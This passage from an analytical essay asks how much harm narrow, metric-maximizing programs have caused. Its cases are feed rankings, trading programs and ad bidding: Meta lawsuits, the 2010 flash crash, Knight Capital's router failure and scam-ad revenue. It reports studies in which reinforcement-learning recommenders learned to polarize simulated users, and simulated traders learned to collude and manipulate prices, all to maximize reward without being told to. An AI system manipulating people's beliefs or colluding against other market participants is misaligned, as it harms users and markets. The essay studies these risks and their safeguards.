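Most of these sums do not measure harm. The New Mexico penalty is the number of violations multiplied by an amount that legislators fixed, and the $17 billion was negotiated. *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Associated Press, 2026) reports an even larger judgment against Meta, which followed a jury's finding that the company had deceived people about privacy and content moderation on Facebook.

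The $567 million comes closest to an estimate of damage, because $420 million of it is for treating young people. But it covers only one state, and it reflects everything the judge found wrong with Facebook and Instagram, including their contribution to the sexual exploitation of children.

The Los Angeles jury decided one person's case. A "substantial factor" need not be the sole cause, and the verdict doesn't show how many others were similarly harmed. Meta maintains that teenagers' mental health is too complex to trace to a single app. Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, but even if the plaintiffs won them all, the verdicts would establish harm to those plaintiffs, not the total harm across the population.

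### Ranking and the features around it

Most of the design features in these cases are not rankings. Kaley's lawyers concentrated on infinite scroll, which gives a feed no end, and on autoplay, which starts the next video without a click. They had a legal reason to do so, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, protects platforms from liability for what other people post, and a claim against the ranking would have come close to a claim against the posts. The New Mexico judge did include content recommendations, along with endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications, in a list of features Meta used to keep people on its platforms longer. Neither court worked out how much of the harm each feature caused.

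The features are also hard to separate in principle, because they change what a ranking can do. With infinite scroll, the program makes more choices per visit, so small harms have more chances to accumulate. Autoplay gives the ranking a more direct effect, since the top-ranked video plays unless the viewer stops it. A notification is a different kind of action, because it reaches someone who isn't using the app. If a notification wakes a child at midnight and the child then watches forty videos, all of these features contributed to the lost sleep, and assigning a third of it to the ranking would be arbitrary.

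The remedies mostly limit the features around the ranking too. Under the proposed settlement with the states, Meta would put a hard cap on the time children can spend on Instagram and Facebook each day and send them no push notifications during weekday school hours. The cap would limit how many items a child sees, however the program orders them. The settlement also includes controls on harmful material about eating disorders and self-harm, which would remove some items from the ranking.

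Meta argued in a motion that Kaley was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms themselves, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. That distinction may decide the appeal, but it doesn't help determine how much of the harm came from ranking. If a different ordering would have spared Kaley some of the harm, the ranking contributed to that harm, whoever made the videos.

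A separate dispute concerns ranking itself. A Californian law bars companies from using algorithmic feeds to deliver content to children without parental consent, and Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that a federal judge has again refused to block it. Such a law removes the metric maximizer for some users but leaves infinite scroll in place, so comparing children before and after could isolate the effect of the ranking, which the verdicts can't do. The comparison would still only test switching the ranking off, so it would have the weakness that Gauthier and colleagues identified.

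Nobody yet has a credible figure for the total harm from ranking. The damage has been bounded only in the sense that it has fallen short of a global catastrophe. It may still have been large, especially in Myanmar, where critics accuse Facebook of helping to spread hatred before the massacres of the Rohingya.

### Followers and creators

X's program draws some of its candidate posts from the accounts a user follows, so a ranking that leads someone to follow an activist today changes which posts the program can choose from next month. The effect can build on itself, as the repeated movements of the 737 MAX's stabilizer did. An engineer who examined one ranking at a time would see nothing unusual, because each feed would be a reasonable response to the accounts the user had chosen to follow.

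Ranking also changes what people write. In the invented example of X's scoring, a quarrelsome post scored 0.24 and a calmer one 0.15. The program can't write a quarrelsome post, but a creator who publishes both kinds will soon notice which kind gets an audience. If creators then publish more quarrelsome posts, even readers who have switched to a chronological feed will see more of them.

In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal Facebook documents that described complaints from European political parties. The parties said they had been pushed towards negative posts after Facebook changed its ranking in 2018 to favour comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. This is only the party's own account, and a party has an obvious motive to blame Facebook for its own negativity. Still,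 it is striking that professionals described the incentive so exactly.

In 2021, William Brady and colleagues analyzed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people and found a similar pattern among ordinary users. Users who received more likes and shares than usual for expressing outrage were more likely to express it later. The study concerns feedback from other people rather than ranking, but a ranked feed amplifies that feedback by showing successful posts to more readers.

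None of the feed experiments could have detected this kind of harm. They compare people on different feeds at the same time, and both groups read posts by the same creators and parties. If ranking had made politics nastier for everyone, both groups would have been equally exposed, and the experiments would have found no difference between them. To detect it, an experiment would have to assign different rankings to whole countries or regions and then wait for the creators to adjust.

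### Russell's claim about predictable users

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the stronger accusation that content-selection algorithms change their users. These algorithms typically maximize the probability that a user clicks. Russell argues that they can get more clicks by making users more predictable than by just showing them what they already like. He thinks that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and that the algorithms therefore learn to make users more extreme. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO.

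If he is right, a narrow action space has already failed badly as a safeguard. His argument assumes that a feed can change a person's preferences, that people with extreme preferences click more reliably, and that the program gains from clicks that come long after the items that caused the change.

Suppose a moderate user clicks on 10% of the items that suit her best, while an extreme user would click on 20%. Ten provocative items in a row would make her extreme, but she clicks on only 4% of them while they are doing it. A program that maximizes the chance of the next click will never show her one, because 4% is less than 10%. A program that maximizes clicks over the next 30 items has to compare two plans:

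suit her throughout: 30 × 0.10 = 3 clicks

provoke her first: 10 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.20 = 4.4 clicks

It provokes her. With 16 items to go, the plans would tie, and with fewer than 16 she would be safe.

Feeds don't usually end after a fixed number of items. Engineers who train a program to look ahead often use a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, and multiply each reward by γ once for every step of delay. In this example, provoking the user is the better plan if

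0.04 × (1 − γ¹⁰) + 0.20 × γ¹⁰ > 0.10

This simplifies to γ¹⁰ > 0.375, so γ has to be above about 0.91. The program's action space is the same whatever the value of γ, but this one setting in the training code determines whether the program's objective favors radicalizing her.

A short-horizon program can still change people by accident. If the provocative items had drawn clicks 11% of the time from the start, it would have shown them for that reason alone, and the user would have ended up just as extreme. But such a program never shows items that get fewer clicks now in order to change someone, so it does this kind of damage only when the damaging items are also the most clickable ones available.

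### The simulations

Reinforcement learning is the method that can learn to look ahead in this way. Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh tested it on simulated users in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They assumed that exposure to opposing political views can make people more polarized, an effect that Christopher Bail and colleagues had reported from a 2018 study of social media users. They then trained a simple program to maximize clicks, without instructing it to polarize anyone. It learned to make early recommendations that polarized the simulated users, which made later clicks more reliable because it could then recommend items that matched the users' new views.

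Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, took up the same idea but worried instead that a company might manipulate people on purpose. He designed rewards to encourage his programs to manipulate simulated users' political beliefs. He wanted to show a possible future use of such systems, and did not claim that tampering was already happening or that current recommenders were capable of it.

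In 2022, Micah Carroll, Russell and colleagues proposed that companies use records of past behaviour to predict, before releasing a new recommender, how it would shift users' preferences. They also proposed penalizing shifts outside a range that the designers consider safe, such as the changes users would have gone through without the system's interference. In their simulations, recommenders with the penalty avoided manipulation and still produced engagement. Like the counterfactual Oracle, the penalty removes nothing from the action space, so the protection depends on how accurately the designers predict how people change.

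All these results depend on how the simulated users behave. Evans and Kasirzadeh built in a reaction that the program could exploit, and the program found it. This shows that manipulation can happen without anyone intending it, but not how strongly real people react or whether a real system could detect the reaction.

### The evidence from real feeds

There are good reasons to doubt that deployed recommenders do much of what Russell describes. Changing someone's preferences is difficult, and the extra clicks from doing so may be too few to detect amid random variation in what people click on. A program can usually gain more, and sooner, by better predicting what people already like. Some apparent changes in preference also aren't real. If a recommender shows someone a cookery channel and she then watches all of it, she may simply have learned that the channel exists.

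Large platforms have enough users to detect small effects despite random variation. Suppose each user sees 30 items and has about a 10% chance of clicking on each, independently of the others, and a manipulative version of the feed earns one extra click per hundred users. A company comparing the two versions would need roughly 420,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Meta can run a test that large, but most academics can't.

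By the same arithmetic, manipulation could arise without reinforcement learning. If a company ran several versions of a short-horizon program for months and kept whichever had the most engagement at the end, it would be selecting for long-term effects on users, even though no version optimized for those effects.

Some companies also use reinforcement learning. Chan and colleagues named Meta, YouTube and Spotify, and in 2018 Facebook's engineers described using it to decide which notifications to send. But this is not enough to establish Russell's conclusion, because a system may optimize only a few steps ahead or have no useful information about how a user's preferences are changing. To confirm it, an investigator would need to find a recommender repeatedly showing people items they were less likely to click on, because of the effect on their later clicks. That requires a platform's internal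 records, and no outside researcher has published such a finding.

The experiment on X partly tests the process Russell describes. If the ranking made money by pushing people towards whichever extreme was nearer, Democrats should have moved left and Republicans right, and affective polarization should have risen. Gauthier and colleagues found neither. The ranked feed did show people in both camps more posts from activists on their own side, but a program that only predicts the next click would do that too. Seven weeks may be too short for Russell's process to show an effect. X's published ranker also scores posts one at a time, which does little to reward changing people.

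The best-documented feed is ranked by a program with a short horizon. The programs that learned to manipulate people also only chose what to show next, but they optimized for results further in the future. This supports one of the rival explanations to the narrow action space for the recommenders' record. Ranking posts may have done limited damage partly because the programs were rewarded little for planning.

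## Trading programs: how much harm came from placing orders

US regulators have reconstructed two failures of trading programs in detail: the flash crash of 6 May 2010 and the breakdown of Knight Capital's order router on 1 August 2012. Like the 737 MAX case, both are useful for judging worst-case harm, although neither is a clear example of metric maximization. The seller in the flash crash used an execution program, which carries out a sale that people have already decided on, and Knight's router malfunctioned.

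### The flash crash, minute by minute

The staffs of the SEC and the CFTC, which regulate American securities and futures markets, jointly investigated the crash. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes their findings at length. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, so selling it protects the owner of a share portfolio if prices fall.

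The company's program had one rule, to keep its sales at 9% of the whole market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale would take.

Under such a rule, the program sells faster when trading is busier. If the market trades 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program's target is 900 a minute, and if trading rises to 50,000, the target rises to 4,500. The rule in effect used volume as a proxy for the number of willing buyers. But volume also rises when frightened traders pass the same contracts back and forth, and the program then sells faster into a market with fewer real buyers. According to CFTC figures reported by the FIA, the futures industry's trade association, E-mini volume between 2:30 and 3:00 was ten times its average. The sale took about 20 minutes. Posner, in *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*, cites a newspaper report that a sale of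 this size would usually take five hours.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within very short periods, were among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. These traders could not have absorbed the whole sale. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the market's short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, or 8% of what the fund was selling.

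Other buyers were disappearing. In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, Berman (2010) reports that he and other SEC staff found standing orders to buy E-minis had fallen from about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day to 15,000 by 2:40 p.m. and only about 1,000 some four minutes later. The price fell about 5% in five minutes.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It does this when a chain of stop orders would move the price by more than 6 index points, roughly half a percent. Stop orders are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, so one sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and the market reopens with an auction. The price steadied after the pause and then rose, and by 3:08 it was almost back to where it had been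 before the fall.

Many individual shares fell furthest after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. Some shares sold for a penny or less. Procter & Gamble was down 23% at one point and 36% a minute later, and Berman wonders why nobody in the market would spend $25 million to buy it at the 23% discount. The exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to the Associated Press.

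### What ended the crash

The program could only sell futures, and it kept selling them throughout, so this restriction did not end the fall in price. It sold about 35,000 contracts while the price was falling and the other 40,000 after 2:45, mostly while the price was rising. The total of 75,000 limited the program's own sales but not how other traders reacted to them.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, used the same facts to defend the seller, pointing out that the fund made less than 5% of all sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. Berman's account suggests that this figure understates the fund's role, because the order took several minutes to have its full effect, and did so by changing what other traders' programs did. But the fund's later sales into a rising market show that the order could not cause a crash unless buyers were also scarce.

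The timing suggests that the five-second pause helped. CME Group says the pause let traders supply new orders, though it has an interest in praising its own software. Five seconds is ample time for a program to reconsider, though hardly enough for a person, and the auction brought the new orders together at one price. Some individual shares, which had no uniform pause across exchanges, lost nearly all their value. This is only a rough comparison, since buyers of shares withdrew later than buyers of futures and partly because futures had fallen. The FIA reports that the gap between buying and selling prices in the E-mini market soon returned to normal after the pause, but the number of orders near the current price remained much lower than before.

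Some safeguards made the crash worse. Trading firms told Berman's colleagues that they had pulled back because they were reaching their own limits on positions, risk and losses, or no longer trusted their price data. A firm that stops trading in a crash protects itself but removes a possible buyer from the market. A limit that reduces the worst-case harm from one program can therefore increase the harm from many programs if they all stop at different moments. The SEC responded by approving a trial in which every exchange would pause trading in a share whose price moved 10% within five minutes.

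People intervened mainly by cancelling trades afterwards. The kind of action did limit the harm here, because a trade is a change in ownership records that an exchange can reverse. Much of the remaining damage was a transfer from people who sold too cheaply to those who bought from them. Those sellers still lost money, because trades at bad but not absurd prices stood.

### How 212 orders became four million trades

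Knight Capital, a broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. Its router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the router's failure to decisions going back nine years.

In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg, a function of the router, but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when a customer's order was complete, and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 it installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician didn't install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

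On 1 August the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly, but on the eighth server the reused setting started Power Peg. Because the counter no longer worked, that server kept sending orders for customer requests it had already filled. From 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, had sold short another $3.15 billion, and lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading while the price moved by more than 10%.

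The individual trades were small, averaging about 100 shares and a loss of about $115 each. A cap on order size would have had to be impractically strict to prevent the total loss. The danger came from the number of actions, as it did with the advertising bids that cost at most $10 each.

Knight had a total limit, but nobody had connected it to the router. The unexplained trades collected in an account with a position limit of $2 million, and the software that displayed the account's positions could not stop orders and did not show the limit. Knight was adding positions at an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at $2 million would have stopped the router almost at once.

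### What ended the Knight failure

Knight's staff eventually stopped the orders, but they had missed earlier chances to prevent them and at one point made things worse. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning Power Peg, but the e-mails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once the trouble began, staff guessed that the new code was to blame and removed it from the seven servers that were working correctly, which then began to run Power Peg too.

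The market did not stop the router, even though Knight was visibly moving prices. Knight's capital did not stop it either. Capital is the owners' money, and it determined who bore the loss because it absorbs a firm's losses before anyone else has to pay. A capital requirement makes a firm keep enough of this money, but it doesn't stop a program that is already sending orders. The SEC records that Knight had "significant net capital problems" afterwards, and its parent company combined with another trading firm, GETCO, the following year.

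If the router had continued at the same rate until the market closed, Knight's positions would have reached about $58 billion. Losses beyond Knight's capital would have fallen on the firms that had to settle its trades. Somebody would probably have intervened long before that, but the router's action space would not have prevented the positions from growing that large.

An SEC rule that took effect in 2011 already required brokers to block orders that would take them past preset capital thresholds. The rule turns a capital limit, normally imposed from outside a program, into a restriction on the program's actions. Knight's failure is therefore decent evidence that blocking orders past such a threshold would have contained the harm, though it is poor evidence that limiting a program to placing orders is enough.

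### A market with fewer halts

A cryptocurrency crash in October 2025 gives some idea of what happens with fewer outside limits. Crypto markets trade around the clock and lack the automatic halts that stock markets have. After a threat of 100% tariffs on China, exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of leveraged positions in about a day, according to FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025). Galaxy, a crypto finance company, counted just over $17 billion, which would still be the largest daily total on record.

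*Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) explains how these liquidations work. A trader puts up $1,000 and takes a $10,000 position that gains if the price rises. A 10% fall would use up the $1,000, so the exchange's software might close the position after a 9% fall. Closing it means selling, which pushes the price down and can force the software to close someone else's position. If the price drops 12% before the software sells, the trader has lost $1,200 and the exchange is $200 short.

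An exchange has an insurance fund for such shortfalls. When the fund is not enough, many exchanges use *autodeleveraging*, in which software closes winning traders' positions and uses some of their profit to cover the gap. On 10 October the exchange Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes. Chitra estimates that Hyperliquid's rule cost the winners between $45 million and $51.7 million more than necessary. Autodeleveraging changes who bears the losses from a cascade but, unlike a trading halt, is not meant to interrupt it.

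The $19 billion is the size of the positions that exchanges closed, which is much larger than the traders' losses. If every position had been ten times the trader's own money, as in Chitra's example, traders would have had about $1.9 billion of their own money at stake.

No wider financial crisis followed, which counts against the idea that only halts prevent automated trading from causing a catastrophe. But the comparison has several weaknesses. Crypto exchanges let traders take positions of up to 125 times their own money, compared with about 10 to 15 times for American index futures, so borrowing may have contributed more to the cascade than the lack of halts did. The writer Molly White reports accusations that some exchanges deliberately halted trading and blamed technical faults. Crypto is also less connected to banks and pensions than the stock market is, and this separation is another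 outside limit on harm, though it may be weakening. The BIS, an organization of central banks, cites the crash as an example of how risks at crypto firms can spread, and sees a growing potential for spillovers.

Liquidation software follows fixed rules, as the 2010 seller did. Researchers have mostly had to use simulations to study trading programs that learn to maximize profit.

### Programs that learned to trade like a cartel

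In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) put several learning programs into a simulated market. In each round the programs receive an asset's true value and choose how much to buy or sell. Other simulated traders place random orders, and a market maker sets a price after seeing the total of all orders. The programs cannot communicate, and nobody tells them to cooperate.

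Each program tries to solve the following problem, in the notation of Dou and colleagues:

V(s) = the maximum, over orders x in X, of E[u | s, x] + ρ × E[V(s′) | s, x]

Here s is the current situation, u is the profit from this round, s′ is the situation in the next round, and ρ is a discount factor, like γ in the recommender example. The action space is X, the set of order sizes. A program starts without these expected values and estimates them using a method called Q-learning. It keeps a table with an estimate for each order in each situation, tries different orders, and updates the estimates from the results.

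Informed traders have a reason to buy less than they otherwise would, because their own buying raises the price they pay. Suppose two programs know an asset is worth $12 more than its current price, and each unit either program buys raises the price by $1. A program's profit is the number of units it buys times what remains of the $12 difference after both have bought.

| Orders | First program's profit | Second program's profit |
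|---|---|---|
| Both buy 4 | $16 | $16 |
| Both buy 3 | $18 | $18 |
| First buys 4, second buys 3 | $20 | $15 |

Both programs earn more if each buys 3, as a cartel would arrange, than if each buys 4. But in a single round, either can gain $2 by buying 4 while the other buys 3. If both buy 4, each earns $16. This competitive outcome is better for the market, because the larger orders move the price closer to what the asset is worth.

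Dou and colleagues found that the programs learned to trade less aggressively than competing traders would, and so earned profits above the competitive level. The market became less liquid, making it harder to trade without moving the price, and prices became less accurate. The programs came to trade this way by two different routes, depending on the market.

The *price-trigger* mechanism appeared when there was little random trading and prices did not respond too efficiently to information. Each program observes the last price but not its rivals' orders. In the example, the price rises by $6 if both programs cooperate and by $7 if one cheats by buying an extra unit. After a price that suggests cheating, the programs trade aggressively for a while, which cuts everyone's profits. Cheating gains $2 once and loses $2 in each round of punishment, so with three rounds of punishment it is unprofitable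 unless the program heavily discounts future profits.

This mechanism works only if programs can detect cheating from the price. If random orders often move the price by $3 in either direction, a program can infer almost nothing from a rise of $7. Dou and colleagues prove that when random trading is heavy, or prices are very efficient, even perfectly rational traders could not sustain a cartel this way.

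The programs earned cartel-like profits in those markets anyway, through a flaw in how they learned. Profits vary more on large orders than on small ones. When a random order moves the price by $3, the profit on 4 units changes by $12 and the profit on 3 units by only $9. Sooner or later a program has a run of bad luck with a large order and lowers its estimate of that order's value. It then stops placing the order, so the estimate stays too low. After a run of good luck, the program keeps placing the order, and later results correct the estimate. Over time the programs abandon aggressive orders that would have been profitable. Because they all do this, together they trade like a cartel. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

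One rival explanation for the good record of narrow systems is that they were too weak to do much damage. This result complicates that explanation. The programs kept prices inaccurate because they were poor learners, and better algorithms might have competed the profits away. Weak systems can't do harm that requires skill, but many of them can still do harm by making the same mistake.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the researchers say there was none. His objection is reasonable, especially for the programs that merely learned badly, but the choice of word doesn't change the prices other investors get.

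A more serious doubt is whether real markets resemble the simulation. Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, argues that results from such experiments should carry over because programs, unlike human volunteers, have no awareness of whether they are in a laboratory. But a program that behaves the same way in both places can still face a different market, with changing conditions and more competitors, some using other methods. In the main experiments, every program used the same algorithm with the same settings, which made collusion easier. Dou and colleagues reply that real firms often build on similar models, and present their study as a proof of concept, not an estimate of how much collusion exists. Researchers can't yet check the study's findings against market data because they don't know which traders use which algorithms.

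### The same orders with planning added

The programs in that study mostly react to past results. Goldstein summarizes a second study in which he, Dou and Ji made the programs better at anticipating how the market would develop. The market also contained momentum traders, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall.

The planning programs learned to manipulate prices. When good news raised the value of the asset, they bought enough to push the price well above that value, let the momentum traders follow, and then sold as the price came back down. They profited at the momentum traders' expense and made the price more volatile. They did this together, again without communicating. The reactive programs did not behave this way.

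Both versions could only trade, but they differed in how well they could look ahead. Like the simulations in which recommenders learned to polarize their users, this result supports the rival explanation that short planning horizons, rather than narrow action spaces, have limited the harm so far.

Because the simulated traders could only place orders, they could not spread false rumours or bribe an analyst, as a human manipulator might. Any harm they caused had to come through prices, where an exchange can observe it and a halt can interrupt it. But no limit on individual orders would have prevented the cartel, because its orders were smaller than competitive ones. All of them would have passed the price collars and maximum order sizes that ESMA requires.

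A limit on total positions would restrict manipulators more, since they have to buy a lot before they can sell, but it would also restrict honest traders with good reasons to buy as much. Regulators have traditionally told the two apart by looking for evidence of communication or intent. Goldstein argues that this approach may have to change, because these programs left no such evidence. The Bank of England's 2026 proposals on agentic trading are part of the same debate. Advertising auctions raise a similar problem, since bidding programs also compete repeatedly against the same rivals.

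## Bidding programs: how much harm came from setting bids

A bidding program's main output is one number per auction, so by most measures its action space is the smallest of the three. Economists have also proved something close to a limit on how much such programs can reduce value to advertisers. The proof doesn't cover harm to the people who see the ads, who make most of the complaints about online advertising.

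### How a target becomes a bid

Google's target-return service is an example of *autobidding*, in which a program turns an advertiser's goal and spending limits into bids. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta (2019), in *Autobidding with Constraints*, worked out the best way to do this in a *truthful* auction, one in which a bidder who cared only about profit would bid exactly what the ad is worth. The simplest example is the second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. For an advertiser with a budget and a target return, the program should multiply every predicted value by the same constant:

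bid = m × predicted value

The program has to find m while bidding. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by Google researchers, describes one method. After each auction, the program compares the cost with the average that the budget allows and adjusts its next bid accordingly.

Suppose a ski shop and a shoe shop want two batches of ad space, one beside searches for "ski boots" and the other beside searches for "leather shoes". A second-price auction decides who gets each batch. Each shop wants as much value as possible without spending more in total than the total value it receives.

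| | "Ski boots" | "Leather shoes" |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to the ski shop | $100 | $0 |
| Worth to the shoe shop | $11 | $90 |

The ski shop's program bids $100 and $0. If the shoe shop's program sets m to 1, it bids $11 and $90, wins only the second batch and pays nothing for it. It could still spend $90 without breaking its limit, so it raises m to 11 and bids $121 and $990. Now it wins both batches and pays $100 for the first, which is worth only $11. It is still within its limit because the two batches are worth $101 in total.

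The ski shop can't win the first batch back without paying $121 for something worth $100. Neither program can do better by changing its bids, so this is an equilibrium. The two shops together get $101 of value, when they could have had $190.

### A guarantee of half the value

Aggarwal and colleagues prove that the result can't be much worse than this. If every advertiser uses such a program, and the programs reach an equilibrium in a second-price auction, then

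total value in equilibrium ≥ ½ × greatest possible total value

An advertiser's value counts only up to its budget. The *price of anarchy* is economists' term for the gap between the total value advertisers get and the greatest possible total. In the example, the shops get 53% of the greatest possible value.

Deng, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Autobidding Auctions in the Presence of User Costs*, give a short version of the proof for advertisers who have a target return but no budget. Call the advertiser who values an ad slot most its rightful winner. No program gains by bidding below its predicted value, since that only loses slots it could have bought for less than they were worth. Each auction therefore ends in one of two ways:

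- The rightful winner wins and receives the greatest possible value for that slot.
- Someone else wins and pays at least the rightful winner's bid, which is at least the greatest possible value for that slot.

The value that rightful winners receive plus the payments that other winners make is at least the greatest possible total value. The value that rightful winners receive can't exceed the total value in equilibrium, because it is part of that total. The other winners' payments can't exceed it either, because no advertiser spends more than the value it receives. The equilibrium value is therefore at least half the greatest possible total. In the example, the two amounts are $90 and $100, which add up to $190, and neither exceeds the equilibrium value of $101.

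This limit is weaker than a limit on worst-case harm, which would hold however the programs chose among the permitted bids. The theorem assumes that the programs bid well and predict values correctly, so a broken program that bid at random could do worse.

The programs may also never reach an equilibrium. The 2024 survey cites a result that three programs using simple bidding rules can cycle forever. It also describes learning methods, including one from *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (2023), that guarantee about half the possible value even if the bids never settle.

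The guarantee also depends on the auction rules. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, the total value can fall to 1/n of the optimum when n advertisers have both budgets and target returns. The total is again guaranteed to be at least half the optimum if no single slot is worth more to an advertiser than its whole budget.

### Adding the people who see the ads

The theorem counts the money a fraudster takes as value. If an ad slot is worth $5 to a fraudster and $4 to a charity, it is efficient for the fraudster to win, however much the viewers lose.

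Deng and colleagues examined what happens when the auctioneer subtracts the cost to viewers from each bid. This works well for bidders who maximize profit, but it can fail badly for autobidders. Suppose there is only one advertiser. It wins a slot if its bid exceeds the cost to viewers, and it then pays that cost. The first slot is worth $110 to the advertiser and costs viewers $100, for a net benefit of $10. The second is worth $1 and costs viewers $9, for a net loss of $8.

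A profit-seeking bidder would buy only the first slot. An autobidder with m set to 10 bids $1,100 and $10 and wins both. It pays $109 for $111 of value, so it still meets its target, because the surplus on the good ad covers the loss on the harmful one. But the net benefit falls from $10 to $2. With other numbers, the net benefit can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the optimum, so the guarantee falls from one half to zero.

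They propose multiplying the harm to viewers by a factor before subtracting it. They prove that suitable factors restore a guarantee of one half if the factors vary by auction, or one quarter if they vary by advertiser. The program can still submit any bid, but the auctioneer has to know how much each ad harms its viewers.

### Who sees the job ads

On some platforms, the bid is only part of what decides an auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give Meta's formula:

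total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's estimate of how likely this user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Small differences in this rate can have large effects, because the ad with the highest total wins the whole slot. In an invented example, a lumber company and a supermarket both bid $1 a click for job ads of equal quality. Meta predicts that 1.2% of men and 0.9% of women will click on the lumber ad, and that 1% of both will click on the supermarket ad. If no other ads compete, every man sees the lumber ad and every woman sees the supermarket ad.

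Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, found differences nearly that extreme on Facebook. They bought ads for eleven kinds of job, with the same target audience, budget and bidding strategy for each. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black. Housing ads with identical targeting reached audiences that ranged from about 51% to over 72% Black.

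To find the cause, the researchers made some ad images almost completely transparent, so people saw only a white square. When they targeted all US users, ads with hidden images that would stereotypically interest men reached an audience that was about 60% male, compared with about 45% for images that would stereotypically interest women. Users couldn't have reacted to images they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have classified the images and chosen the audience from its own predictions.

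These figures show who saw a small set of ads, not how many people missed out on a job or a home, and Ali and colleagues avoid generalizing to all job and housing ads. But as with rankings, an engineer who inspected one bid at a time would miss the harm, which is visible only when the bids are taken together.

Under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta agreed to bring the audience for each housing ad closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. Its software now measures the difference while an ad runs and raises or lowers the bids to reduce it. Imana and colleagues found that this reduces the difference, but that advertisers pay more per person, so the same money reaches fewer people. The correction works by setting bids, as did the system that caused the problem, and Meta changed the purpose of the bids without changing the range of possible bids.

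### Scam ads

The largest known harm in these auctions comes from what some advertisers sell. In late 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its annual revenue, or $16 billion, according to Reuters' *Meta earning a fortune on fraudulent ads, internal documents show* (2025).

According to the full Reuters article, which Gulf Times published as *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*, Meta also estimated that its platforms showed users about 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud, and that it earned about $7 billion a year from them. In a May 2025 presentation, its safety staff estimated that the platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States.

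Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters the documents gave "a selective view". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it included many legitimate ads, and said the company had later arrived at a lower figure, which he declined to share. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025.

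None of these figures measures what victims lost, but the $7 billion allows a rough guess. To stay in business, scammers who use their own money must take at least as much from victims as they spend on ads. So if most of the "higher risk" ads were scams, victims probably lost billions of dollars a year. This guess would be too high if many scammers paid with stolen cards.

Advertisers, not the bidding software, devised these scams. They supplied the ads, much as creators supply a recommender with posts, and the auction determined who saw them. According to the documents, people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because Meta's system personalizes ads to users' interests. Meta's formula could produce this effect, since if someone's past clicks double the estimated action rate, a scammer's bid to reach that person counts for twice as much.

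Meta bans advertisers only if its automated systems estimate at least a 95% chance that they are committing fraud. Since 2024 it has charged other suspected scammers more to win ad auctions, a policy it calls "penalty bids". Stone said that in tests, scam reports declined and ad revenue fell slightly. But higher prices should drive out the least profitable scams first, and the scams that take the most from each victim can best afford to stay.

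Protecting viewers also costs the platform money. According to a document from February 2025, the team that vets advertisers could not take any action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. Stone said this figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

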